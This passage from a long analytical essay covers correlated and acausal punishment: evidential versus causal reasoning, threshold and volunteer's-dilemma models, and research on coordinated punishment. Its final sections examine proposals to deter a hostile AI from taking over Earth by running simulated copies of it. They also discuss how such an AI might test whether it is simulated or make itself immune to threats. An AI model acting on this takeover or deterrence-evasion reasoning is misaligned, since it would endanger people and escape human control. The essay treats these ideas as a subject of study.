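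A punisher that is unsure which theory is right might weigh each by its probability of being correct. With a *k* of 50, punishing loses it 0.9 if the causal theory is correct and gains it 4 if the evidential theory is. Punishing then has the higher expected value if the evidential theory is more than about 18% likely to be correct. This assumes that losses under one theory can be set against gains under the other, which a causal theorist who regards the evidential gain as an illusion has no reason to accept.

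### How far do separate agents think alike?

*Superrationality*, a post to the extropy-chat mailing list some twenty years after Hofstadter's experiment, relied mainly on his failure to persuade people. His friends and colleagues had not accepted the argument, and no experts used it to explain games or economies. The post argued that if the logic were sound, "we'd know about it by now". Theorists such as Tohmé and Viglizzo have since taken up the idea, but defining superrationality doesn't show that anyone practises it.

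The experiment is limited evidence about correlation. The result of 14 to 6 rules out that intelligent people all reach the same answer, but a weaker correlation could easily produce such a split. The result also doesn't show that the defectors were reasoning causally. Suppose an evidential theorist among the friends had no idea how people choose, and thought every possible share of cooperators equally likely. It would then put each other friend's chance of cooperating at two-thirds if it cooperated itself, and at one-third if it defected. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it could expect $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting, so it would defect. (This calculation is not Hofstadter's.) The same difference of a third would be more than enough for the self-interested punisher with 100 others, whose *k* would be about 34.

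Correlation of this kind tends to disappear as agents learn more. Hofstadter pointed out that two distant counties can vote alike in election after election because similar pressures act on their voters. But someone who already knows how such counties vote learns almost nothing from their own vote. Likewise, once the ignorant punisher finds out that 30% of agents like itself punish, its decision is no longer evidence about the rest, and its *k* falls from 17 to 1. The decision could also add nothing if the punisher has already noticed that it is inclined to punish and drawn its conclusions about the others from that. An updateless punisher that reasons evidentially would avoid both losses by keeping to the policy that looked best before it learned these things. Punishers who never meet are at least unlikely to find out what the others chose.

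Correlation can also spread doubt. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, imagined twenty people who each sit alone in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter found it obvious that he should refrain, while Wolf said he would press. A player who wavers slightly has evidence that the other nineteen are wavering too, which makes a press much more likely and gives the player more reason to waver. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players might succumb to it faster than slow ones. Punishers avoid this problem under constant returns, because whether *k*β exceeds *c* doesn't depend on how many others are punishing.

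The participant in *When should you punish someone for a crime they will commit* who called acausal links negligible was talking about links between individuals. For a punisher, the sum of those links matters, and it could be large if there are enough punishers. If a million others are each only a hundredth of a percentage point more likely to punish when A does, *k* is 101. Caspar Oesterheld also relied on large numbers when he introduced "multiverse-wide superrationality" in 2017, an idea now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a very large universe probably contains many agents much like us, and by doing what is good for them, we learn that they do what is good for us.

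Whether such numbers help a self-interested punisher depends on its share of the benefit from each punisher. If each distant punisher still brings it 0.1, a *k* of 101 makes punishing worth 9.1. But if each punisher prevents a fixed amount of harm and everyone shares the benefit, each share shrinks as the group grows. With 1,000 others instead of 100, and the same difference of 0.05, *k* rises from 6 to 51. But if *b* is still 10.1, β falls to about 0.01, and punishing is worth −0.49, slightly less than in the smaller group. If the distant punishers protect only their own surroundings, A gets nothing from them unless it cares about offences there.

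DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably even advanced superintelligences. In his model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This is a serious difficulty for compromises between agents with different values, and it can also affect punishers who object to the same offence. If they share all their values, and each counts everyone's losses as its own, correlation makes no difference to their verdict. Under constant returns, then, correlation matters only to punishers whose aims partly differ, and if DiGiovanni is right, these punishers are likely to be less correlated. It is debatable how his point applies to two punishers who each care only about themselves, because they want different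 outcomes but face the same problem and may reason about it in the same way.

### Does visible similarity change the causal theorist's answer?

If agents can see how similar they are, even causal decision theorists may cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players each submit a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each policy takes as input a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A policy might cooperate if the number is no higher than a threshold chosen by the player, and otherwise defect. In one example, the number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Cooperating adds 3 to the other player's payoff, and defecting adds 1 to one's own.

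If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 in the hope of defecting now and then:

1. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so both players see higher numbers.
2. The player that lowered its threshold defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2.
3. The other player, whose threshold is still 1, defects 10% of the time, which costs the first player 0.3.

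A player therefore gains nothing by lowering its threshold, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Two self-interested punishers would be playing the same game on a smaller scale if *c* were 1 and β were 0.75. Each would save 0.25 by not punishing and would deprive the other of 0.75. In the example, the second player's cooperation falls half as fast as the first player's, so *k* is 1.5 and *k*β is about 1.13, which is greater than *c*. A causal theorist can accept this *k* because changing its policy changes the number that the other player sees.

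If the measure of difference is suitable, players who see only that number can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as players who can read each other's source code. Choosing between equilibria is also less of a problem. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally. The proof covers symmetric games where each player's act contributes a fixed amount whatever the other does, the two-player version of constant returns.

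Learning to cooperate in this way is harder than the theory suggests. When two policies started out random and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting against each other. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only when they had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated policies.

If the number carries no information about the policies, the equilibria are those of the original game. Punishers who never interact have nobody to give them an informative number. One of them may know that another runs on the same code base, but it would know this even if the other had quietly adopted a policy of never punishing. So a self-interested causal theorist again has a *k* of 1 and leaves punishing to others, while an evidential theorist can still treat its own decision as evidence of what the rest will do.

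## What changes when deterrence is not proportional to the number of punishers?

Under constant returns, each extra punisher prevents the same amount of harm and loses the same amount by punishing, so an impartial punisher can decide without knowing how many other agents' decisions are correlated with its own. It can't do this if the value of an extra punisher depends on how many others there are. A threat may have no effect until enough agents commit to it, or one punisher may be enough and the rest redundant. The amount each punisher loses may also depend on how many there are, since an agent that punishes only after an offence loses nothing if the offence never happens.

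The following model is invented, and its punishers are impartial. There are *n* of them, and each adds an expected sanction σ to what a potential offender stands to lose. *F*(*n*σ) is the share of offences that the combined sanction deters, and *H* is the total harm if it deters none. Every punisher punishes every offence that still occurs. This would cost each of them *c* if nobody held back, and costs proportionately less as deterrence improves. The value of having *n* punishers is therefore

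*W*(*n*) = *H*·*F*(*n*σ) − *c*·*n*·(1 − *F*(*n*σ)).

The first term is the harm the punishers prevent, and the second is the loss they take from punishing the offences that still happen. With one punisher, this gives the same threshold as the earlier formula, with *F* in place of *p*. The new formula gives the policy's value before any offence and includes deterrence that works purely through prediction, which a causal decision theorist with no contact would leave out.

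The shape of *F* depends on how much potential offenders have to gain. Each holds back if the expected sanction is larger than its gain from offending. If their gains are evenly spread, each extra punisher deters the same number of offenders. If their gains are all about the same, the first punishers deter nobody, and then one more deters almost everyone.

### Successful threats cost nothing

Suppose first that deterrence is proportional and each punisher deters 1% of offences, so 100 punishers deter them all. *H* is 90 and *c* is 1.

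| Punishers | Harm prevented | Cost of punishing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A lone punisher prevents harm worth 0.9 but loses 0.99 by punishing, because 99% of offences still occur. Each of the first five punishers slightly reduces the net benefit, and each one after that increases it. The total loss from punishing peaks at 50 punishers and falls to zero at 100, when nobody offends. If each punisher lost 1 whether or not anyone offended, 100 punishers would produce a net loss of 10 instead of a net gain of 90.

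Proportional deterrence therefore gives rising returns, and even an impartial punisher needs to know what the others will do. If at least five others will punish anyway, it should join them. If nobody else will punish independently, punishing is worthwhile only if its decision brings at least ten others with it. In general, if *m* others punish regardless and the decision determines what *k* agents do, including the punisher itself, punishing is worthwhile when 2*m* + *k* is greater than 10. The independent punishers count double because each group's deterrence reduces the number of punishments the other group has to carry out.

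The expected number of punishers is not enough to determine the value, because a spread of possible numbers is worth more than its average. An even chance of 20 punishers or only one has an expected value of about 0.96, but ten or eleven punishers for certain, which is close to the average of 10.5, would be worth almost nothing.

The best figures in the table also assume that even the last few potential offenders can be deterred. If a tenth of potential offenders would offend regardless of the policy, 100 punishers are worth 71, and the break-even point rises from 10 punishers to about 21.

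### Sixty punishers or none

Now suppose that 60 punishers deter 90% of offences and that any smaller number deters none. This could happen if nine in ten potential offenders had almost the same amount to gain and nothing could deter the rest. *H* is 300 and *c* is still 1. Forty punishers deter no one and lose 40. Sixty are worth 264, and 100 are worth 260, because the extra forty deter no one else and lose 4 punishing the remaining 10% of offences.

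A punisher's contribution depends on whether it is *pivotal*, meaning that without it the others would fall exactly one short. Joining gains 323 if exactly 59 others punish, loses 1 if fewer do, and loses 0.1 if more do. A punisher that expects the others to fall short should still join if its chance of being pivotal is above about 1 in 324. If it expects them to have enough without it, the chance only needs to be above about 1 in 3,200.

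The table gives these chances for one of 100 agents when the other 99 decide independently.

| Chance that each other agent punishes | Chance of being pivotal | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% | −0.99 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 8.1% | 26 |
| 75% | 0.03% | about 0 |
| 90% | negligible | −0.1 |

Joining the punishers is worthwhile if the others punish with a probability between about 47% and 75%. This leaves two stable outcomes. If the agents start out less than 47% likely to punish, each has reason to withdraw, and eventually nobody punishes. If they start out above 47%, they settle at about 75%, where the expected gain from one more punisher equals the expected loss. Agents who could talk would do slightly better by choosing exactly 60 of them to punish.

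The agents in the table treat each other's choices as fixed. Suppose instead that one of them thinks it equally likely that 80% or 10% of agents like itself punish. It is almost certainly not pivotal in either case, so on a causal view punishing loses about 0.55. An evidential theorist treats its own choice as evidence of which case it is in. The probability of the 80% case is 89% if it punishes and 18% if it doesn't, which makes punishing look better by about 192.

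More correlation isn't always an advantage. If 30 others punish regardless, a decision to punish loses 1 when it stands for one agent and 20 when it stands for 20 agents, but when it stands for 30 it reaches the threshold and gains 294.

Potential offenders who never meet the punishers can't count them exactly, so deterrence rises gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. Suppose their estimates of *n* are off by up to 20 in either direction, with every error equally likely, and nine in ten hold back if they think there are at least 60 punishers. Deterrence then begins at 41 punishers and reaches its maximum at 80. Fifty punishers are worth about 29 instead of −50, because some potential offenders overestimate their number. Sixty are worth 102 instead of 264. No single punisher is decisive, but each one from the 41st to the 80th adds between 6.7 and 8.4.

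All of this assumes that potential offenders would notice if one agent had a different policy. If they predict only what agents of a certain kind tend to do, one agent that quietly abandons the commitment to punish changes nobody's estimate and avoids the burden of punishing. Its choice then affects deterrence only if it is correlated with the choices of others of its kind.

### Punishing only with enough company

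People can avoid some wasted punishment by finding out who will join them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, cite ethnographic evidence that people use gossip to coordinate punishment, and that they punish only when they expect it to work and most of the group thinks it legitimate. They built this into an evolutionary model with random groups of 18, which interact for 25 periods on average. The first period has three stages:

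1. Members can pay to signal that they will punish.
2. Each member decides whether to cooperate, which costs it 0.01 and brings the group a total of 0.02 in one version and 0.04 in another.
3. Punishers who saw at least τ others signal punish anyone who did not cooperate. If too few signalled, they do nothing.

Punishers lose less in total as more members take part, because a heavily outnumbered target can do little harm in return. With the main settings, four punishers together lose a quarter of what one would lose alone.

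A punisher does better than a nonpunisher only in groups with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where each of them is pivotal. With fewer, signalling has lowered its payoff and led to nothing, and with more, the others would have punished without it. As in the invented case, a population without punishers and a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers can both be stable. Natural selection favours punishers only if their share of the population exceeds a level between those two outcomes. With the lower benefit, the mixture is stable only if τ is at least 3.

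Rare punishers can cross this gap if group members are slightly related. Boyd and colleagues used a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. At that relatedness and with the higher benefit, punishers who needed one to three companions spread from very small numbers. With τ at 3, four of the 18 group members were enough for punishment to go ahead, and groups achieved about two-thirds of the gains available at higher thresholds.

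Relatedness has a rough counterpart among agents who never meet, since a punisher whose decision is correlated with others' is also more likely to be among other punishers. The signalling stage has no counterpart, and the falling cost may not carry over either, because isolated punishers don't confront the target together. When Boyd and colleagues assumed constant returns, with the same total cost of punishing however many took part, punishers had to be much more common before their strategy was stable. In the invented model, returns rise instead because well-deterred offences need no punishment.

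Isolated agents could replace the signal with a prediction, each adopting the policy "punish only if at least 59 others have a policy that leads them to punish". In the invented case, 40 agents with this policy would lose nothing, while 40 unconditional punishers would lose 40. But if 100 agents adopt it, the condition is circular, because they could consistently all punish or all refrain. If they could read each other's code and searched for proofs that enough others would punish, the argument from Löb's theorem would lead them all to punish, but agents with only rough models of each other have no such proof.

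Punishers also have to agree on what they are punishing. In *A Model of Categorical Norms, Plausible Deniability and other Quirky Features*, Hoffman (2018) treats coordinated punishment, such as mass protest or multilateral sanctions, as a coordination game in which each participant's beliefs about what others believe are crucial. He uses this to explain why norms are often categorical, like the one against chemical weapons. If the rule were instead to punish governments that killed more than 1,000 people, someone who estimated 1,050 deaths could not be confident that others had estimated more than 1,000, or that those others expected everyone else to have done so. The use of a banned weapon leaves less room for this doubt. Punishers who need others to join in but can't communicate with them have even more reason to punish only offences they would all classify the same way.

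### When one punisher is enough

Sometimes one punisher can be enough for full deterrence. In the third invented case, each of ten agents can maintain the capacity to punish, which lowers that agent's payoff by 1 whether or not the agent uses it. If at least one agent maintains this capacity, the group gains 20.

| Arrangement | Total value |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 |
| All ten act | 10 |
| One designated agent acts | 19 |
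| Each acts with a probability of 28% | about 16.5 |

Agents who think exactly alike can't all conclude that one particular agent should act. If their only options are to act or not act, they will all act, and waste 9. They do better by choosing at random, like the players in Hofstadter's telegram puzzle. If each acts with probability *q*, the expected value is 20(1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰) − 10*q*, which is highest when *q* is about 0.28. On average, nearly three of them then act, and there is a 3.6% chance that nobody does.

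Randomizing only helps if each agent chooses independently. The simulating programs described earlier needed a shared sequence of random numbers, but if these ten agents used a shared sequence in the same way, they would all act or all refrain. The agents also need to know how many of them there are. If each acts with a probability of 28% because it believes there are ten, but there are 100, about 28 will act and the group will lose about 8. Having too many punishers would be harmless if they incurred losses only after an offence and their threat deterred everyone.

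Self-interested agents have a further problem. If each receives a tenth of the benefit, it gains 2 when anyone acts and loses 1 if it acts itself. This is a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each agent would prefer someone else to volunteer. If the agents treat each other's choices as fixed, each acts with a probability of only about 7%, where acting and waiting have the same expected value. There is then a 46% chance that nobody acts, and the expected total value is 10, the same as if everyone acted. Self-interested agents who knew that they would all choose the same probability would go back to 28%, since that is best for each of them too.

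Raihani and Bshary (2011), in *The Evolution of Punishment in n-Player Public Goods Games*, proposed that group punishment is a dilemma of this kind. *Why humans might help strangers* explains their argument that the benefits of punishing probably don't grow in proportion to the number of punishers, so individuals can have a direct reason to punish. This makes punishment easier to explain through evolution, because a punisher can gain more than it loses even if its group gains no advantage. *Why humans might help strangers* also suggests that proportional returns may exist mainly in laboratory games. If so, models that assume proportional returns are a poor guide to when people punish, though distant agents may be different.

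Someone is more likely to volunteer when the stakes are higher. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) concludes that a society can benefit from deliberately increasing the damage that follows if nobody volunteers. In the invented case, if each agent gained 4 instead of 2 when someone acted, the chance that at least one self-interested agent did so would rise from 54% to 79%. Self-interested punishers are therefore less likely to leave the punishment to each other when an offence is grave than when it is minor.

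### Who should be the volunteer?

*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) tested whether people could settle on a volunteer without talking. In each group of four, one randomly chosen member could steal half of what the other three had. The victims then decided separately whether to pay to reclaim the money. One payment restored everyone's share, and any others were wasted. The experiment ran for 30 rounds, with new groups each time, and in the second half the thief also paid a penalty if anyone reclaimed the money.

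In one version, reclaiming cost less than the victim had lost, so the game was a volunteer's dilemma. In the other, it cost more, so a self-interested victim would never pay. The experimenters ran each version with equal costs for all victims and with one "strong" victim whose cost was slightly lower.

| | At least one victim paid | Exactly one paid | Thefts once there was a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
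| Worth paying, equal costs | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Worth paying, one strong victim | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| Not worth paying, equal costs | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Not worth paying, one strong victim | 60% | 53% | 41% |

In theory, self-interested victims with equal costs each pay with a probability of 29.3%, so at least one pays 64.6% of the time. In practice, at least one paid somewhat more often, and many victims paid even when it lost them money, which Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute to a taste for punishing. In both versions, a small difference in cost led to the strong victim doing most of the punishing, fewer victims paying unnecessarily, and thieves stealing less.

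This way of choosing a volunteer needs no conversation, so it might work for agents who never meet. But they would need to know which of them would lose least by punishing, or at least agree on some other feature that singled one of them out. A distant agent may not know whether a stronger one exists, and if they all assume one does, nobody punishes. The participants in the experiment also had up to 30 rounds to see how others behaved.

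In theory, a volunteer's dilemma with ten players has ten equilibria in which a single player volunteers and the rest rely on it, so the volunteer need not be the player who loses least by acting. Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* models how players move between these equilibria when they usually, but not always, choose their best reply. In the long run, the volunteer could be a player who loses relatively much by volunteering but whose behaviour is more stable. Isolated agents can't settle on a volunteer over time, so they would have to derive any shared convention about who acts from what they already know.

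### Living off other people's punishing

In most research on group punishment, the difficulty is that people would prefer others to do the punishing. Those who cooperate but don't punish, called *second-order free riders*, do better than those who do both. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes this as a second free-rider problem created by the solution to the first. Impartial punishers aren't tempted to free ride in this way. When one of them drops out because there are already more than enough punishers, everyone gains.

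Thresholds make second-order free riding less damaging. Boyd and colleagues added a type to their model that never punished but cooperated whenever enough others signalled. This type replaced the nonpunishers and left the share of punishers about the same, because a punisher in a group with exactly enough punishers would still lose by dropping out.

Groups can also collect money in advance to pay for punishment, which researchers call *pool punishment*. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) points out that a pool reveals second-order free riders even when nobody has offended, because they have not paid in. That advantage depends on someone checking the payments. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in earlier models of very large populations, pools rarely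 emerged because too many people left the funding to others. In the paper's own model, a fund that rewarded both cooperation and contributions to the pool could get a pool started, but agents who never interact cannot pay each other such rewards.

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019), the outcome depends heavily on whether potential offenders can tell that a pool for funding punishment exists. The paper simulates a population of 50 playing in groups of five. Players can fund a pool to fine those who don't contribute to a public good, fund a pool to fine those who do, or stay out of the game.

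When players could not observe the pools, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles. A population of cooperators who all funded the pool could resist defectors, but a lone contributor among defectors did worse than the defectors. When only these two types are present, a population made up entirely of either type is therefore stable, even though each contributor adds the same amount to a defector's fine.

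When players could observe the pools, a minority of supporters lived alongside opportunists who cooperated only if a pool was in place. If one supporter is enough to establish a pool, the share of opportunists in equilibrium is

*x* = (γ/(*rc* − *c*))^(1/(*N* − 1)),

where γ is the cost of supporting the pool, *c* is here the contribution to the public good, *r* is the factor that multiplies it, and *N* is the group size. With the default values of 0.7, 1, 3 and 5, this formula gives about 77% opportunists. The remaining 23% are enough to put a supporter in about 73% of groups. This is another volunteer's dilemma, in which each player is indifferent between paying for the pool and hoping that someone else will.

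A potential offender that has no contact with punishers can't observe a pool, but if it predicts punishers accurately, it is in the same position as an opportunist. If it predicts badly, it is closer to the players who couldn't observe the pools. Accurate prediction would let a minority of punishers deter many potential offenders. The simulation's exact shares are less likely to apply here, because they came from successful strategies spreading over many generations.

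A designated enforcer would avoid both free riding and the waste of having ten punishers where one would do, but it needs a reason to punish. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020), the reason is that everybody stops cooperating if the enforcer fails to punish. When enforcement is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish an offender once, as harshly as possible, while everyone else carries on cooperating. If everyone also stopped cooperating after an offense, offenders would have more to fear, but the enforcer would have less cooperation to protect and so less reason to punish. This doesn't work for an isolated enforcer, because nobody would find out that it had failed to punish.

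### Safety in numbers for offenders

So far, every punisher has been able to punish every offence. If punishers can punish only a limited number of offences, deterrence also depends on how many others offend. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models a government that wants to stop activists from joining a movement but can punish only *B* of them. As more activists join, each gains more and is less likely to be punished.

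Suppose *M* activists decide at the same time. Let *g* be what each gains if they all join, before any punishment, and let *C* be the loss from being punished. Everyone joining is an equilibrium if *B*/*M* is less than *g*/*C*. To rule this out, the government's budget has to grow with the number of potential offenders. With the gain of 2 and the loss of 5 from the invented game, it must be able to punish more than 40 of 100 activists, or more than 400 of 1,000.

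If activists decide one after another and the government reacts quickly, the ability to punish a single person can be enough to deter a movement. A government with one punishment left wants to save it, because everyone can safely join once it has been used. But if the movement is about to become so large that the threat of punishing one person no longer frightens anyone, the government gains nothing by waiting, so it punishes. The next activist foresees this and stays home, which stops the movement from growing. If the movement would need more people than that to be worth joining, nobody starts it.

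A protest can grow larger when the government is able to punish more people. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a government that can act only once, punishing up to *B* randomly chosen protesters. The government waits as long as the threat still deters, and a larger *B* deters a larger crowd. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 5, the paper's formula implies that at most 1 person can join in equilibrium if the government can punish 1, at most 6 if it can punish 3, and at most 21 if it can punish 9. These limits are for patient players, and the actual number may be lower. If protesters can't observe the size of the crowd, the government may wait even longer to keep them uncertain, until the crowd is too large to deter.

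Agents who never meet are most like the activists who decide at the same time, because none can react to what another does. Punishers of such agents therefore can't make up for a small budget by acting quickly.

Potential offenders who think alike can also use their similarity to overwhelm the punishers. Suppose there are 100 potential offenders and 30 punishers, who can each punish one offence. A lone offender would certainly be punished and lose 3 overall. If all 100 offend, each has a 30% chance of punishment and gains 0.5 on average. A potential offender that treats the others' choices as fixed, and expects them to hold back, will hold back too. One that reasons as if it were choosing for all 100 will offend, because it expects to gain 0.5 by offending and nothing by holding back. To deter both kinds of potential offender, the punishers would need to be able to punish more than 40 offences.

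Punishers can also choose their targets in a fixed order. Jehiel and Leduc show that if the government can commit itself to punishing the first person who joins, the threat of one punishment can deter everyone without the government having to react quickly, since nobody wants to be first. Agents who act separately have no first offender, but a ranking might serve instead (this extension is not in their paper). Suppose everyone knows that the punisher will always punish the highest-ranked agent who offends. The top-ranked agent holds back because it would certainly be punished. The second agent can predict this, so it knows that it would be the highest-ranked offender and holds back too, and so on down the list.

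The ranking only works if punishers and potential offenders can all derive the same one. It is also vulnerable to fearless agents, who ignore the threat of punishment. If only one agent can be punished and the top-ranked agent is fearless, everyone below can offend safely. Jehiel and Leduc find that if the government can't tell which agents are fearless, its budget of punishments has to exceed their number, because it must punish them too. If it spared them, ordinary activists could escape punishment by pretending to be fearless.

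## Do the best-known proposals for acausal punishment work?

Two proposals from online forums apply this kind of deterrence to artificial intelligence. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested that people could deter a hostile AI through what they would do in a future where it never existed. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people for not helping to create it.

### Nelson's promise

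Nelson presented his idea on the SL4 mailing list with two possible futures. In one, people build a *friendly AI* in 2040, a very powerful system that wants what is good for them. In the other, they accidentally release a hostile AI whose only goal is to calculate a quantity called C to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. Nelson supposed that nobody could change which future came about, and asked what people could still do in 2007. His answer has five steps:

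1. People publicly promise what they will do if the friendly AI arrives.
2. If it does, they ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the hostile AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations.
3. They run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
4. If the copy attacks, they shut it down before it can calculate C. If it makes itself friendly and calculates C harmlessly, they let it finish.
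5. In the other future, the real hostile AI has read the promise on the internet. It can't tell whether it is real or a copy, so it may hold back.

The punishers and the real offender never exist in the same future, so the punishers can only punish copies of the offender. Their promise to do so could still deter an AI that follows causal decision theory, because if the AI is a copy, attacking will get it shut down.

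Let *q* be the probability the AI gives to being a copy, *R* what a copy gains by refraining instead of attacking, and *L* what a real AI gives up by refraining. The AI refrains when

*qR* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which is the same as *q* > *L*/(*L* + *R*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real AI has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it seizes the Earth and a 95% chance if it leaves people alone. *L* is then 4 percentage points, and *R* is 95 points because a copy that attacks never finishes. A *q* of just over 4% is enough to deter this AI, because it wants something finite and can probably get it peacefully.

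The value of *q* depends on how many copies people would run. In the following calculation, which is not Nelson's, *f* is the probability of the friendly future and *M* is the number of copies run there. If the AI weights each copy and each real AI only by the probability of the future it is in, then *q* = *fM*/(*fM* + 1 − *f*). When *f* is one half, a single copy makes *q* 50%. When *f* is 1%, four copies make *q* 3.9% and five make it 4.8%, so the AI in the example would attack if it expected four copies and refrain if it expected five.

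A critic objected that nobody could copy every AI that might arise, because one might want digits of pi, another large primes, and another a constant that interests a single mathematician. *Message to Any Future AI*, which calls the proposal "Rolf Nelson's attack", does have the friendly AI test all possible young rogue AIs. A defender replied that a random sample would do. If one in a million hostile AIs wants a particular constant, and so does one in a million copies, *q* is the same for that AI as for any other. But the mix of AIs in the sample has to match the mix that might really have arisen. If *f* is one half and people run one copy, *q* is 50% when the mix matches. It falls to about 0.1% for a kind of AI that is a thousand times rarer in the sample than it should be.

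### Could the AI refuse to listen?

Another critic argued that the AI has an incentive to make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looks at the outside world. A copy would do the same, so the people running it couldn't influence it. The reply was that they could carry out the threat anyway. In that case, an AI gains nothing from being unable to understand threats unless attacking would have been the better choice anyway. If *q* is 5% in the example above, an AI that can't understand the threat attacks and has a 94% chance of finishing its calculation, while one that understands it refrains and has a 95% chance. But if people spared every copy that couldn't understand threats, real hostile AIs would have good reason to make themselves unable to understand them.

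Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists other reasons an AI might be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before it considers whether it is in a simulation. Its builders might have programmed it to believe its world is real, or it might have evolved to act as if it were. It might also have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson thought the strategy would probably fail, but that it had a non-negligible chance of success, which might justify trying it.

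His later list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), adds that people never change their behaviour in response to simulation arguments, and that other powerful minds may not either. Nelson had earlier noted that Adam Elga described a similar approach with human beings in 2004. Elga concluded that a rational offender should let himself be deterred, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not give in.

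A copy might also care only about what happens in reality. A participant in one discussion gave the example of an AI that thinks it is 50% likely to be a copy. If it is real, it loses 10 by refraining and gains 50 by attacking. If it is a copy, it gains 10 by refraining and loses 100 by attacking. On average, it gets 0 from refraining and −25 from attacking, so it refrains. But if it gives outcomes in a simulation a thousandth of their normal weight, it expects to lose about 5 by refraining and gain about 25 by attacking. Someone else pointed out that this doesn't help Nelson's AI, which wants C calculated, because a calculation inside a simulation is still a real calculation.

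### Would anyone keep the promise?

By 2050, people in the friendly future would be safe and would gain nothing by running copies. They would know that the future in which their promise was meant to help had not happened, so they would face the same credibility problem as a punisher after an offence. Michael Vassar, commenting on Nelson's first list, doubted that people were capable of the necessary commitment. Nelson's second list includes the possibilities that nobody bothers, that people keep a vague promise in some trivial way, and that they consider it unethical to create such a mind.

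He had tried to make the promise easier to keep with an "Open Promise" in November 2007. People would commit to asking an advanced AI, once they had one, which promise would have been best to make, and then to keeping it. The promise could require no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources, and committing to it had to improve humanity's prospects by at least a similar proportion, for example by reducing the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to less than 49.9995%.

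The resources needed to run the copies also depend on how convincing their world has to be. One of Nelson's correspondents suggested that an AI might use more and more computing power to test whether its world had limits. A defender of the proposal replied that a copy has no experience of reality and wouldn't know how much detail to expect. The AI might still calculate that its universe lacks the resources for good simulations, but it could conclude little from that if the world outside could have different physics.

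### Paying instead of threatening

Nelson's original offer does not deter an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible. Simulated paperclips don't count towards that goal, so a copy gains nothing by refraining. *R* is therefore zero, and the AI attacks regardless of *q*.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes offering such an AI planets outside the simulation. A copy that takes over its world receives ten real planets if it commits to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on. A real AI that makes the commitment gives up one planet and can still take the rest of the universe, so it should accept if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

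The AI has to make the commitment before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. If a real AI waited without committing, it would eventually see so much of the universe that a simulation on that scale would seem implausible. Its *q* would fall, and it would then have no reason to spare the Earth.

Sparing people might also delay the AI's expansion into space, which could make it lose resources worth more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within its reach from a year's delay, and he would offer more than ten planets if necessary. He doesn't expect the offer to prevent killing during the takeover, when speed might matter more to the AI.

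Nate Soares raised a different problem, that human success may be much rarer than people's uncertainty suggests. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance only because they don't know which way an almost settled outcome will go. In that case, nearly all the futures that branch off from the present may end the same way. Soares considered the case where success required 75 more coin tosses to come out right. In the formula for *q*, that would make *f* about 1 in 4 × 10²², and reaching 9% would take nearly four billion trillion copies. Matolcsi doubts that the chances are that poor. He also argues that other civilizations sufficiently like ours could run the copies, including ones whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago.

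Matolcsi argues that his offer is not a threat, since most AIs would be glad that someone had created copies of them on these terms. An AI that ignores all threats could therefore accept it. So the version most likely to work mostly replaces punishment with reward.

### Roko's argument and its history

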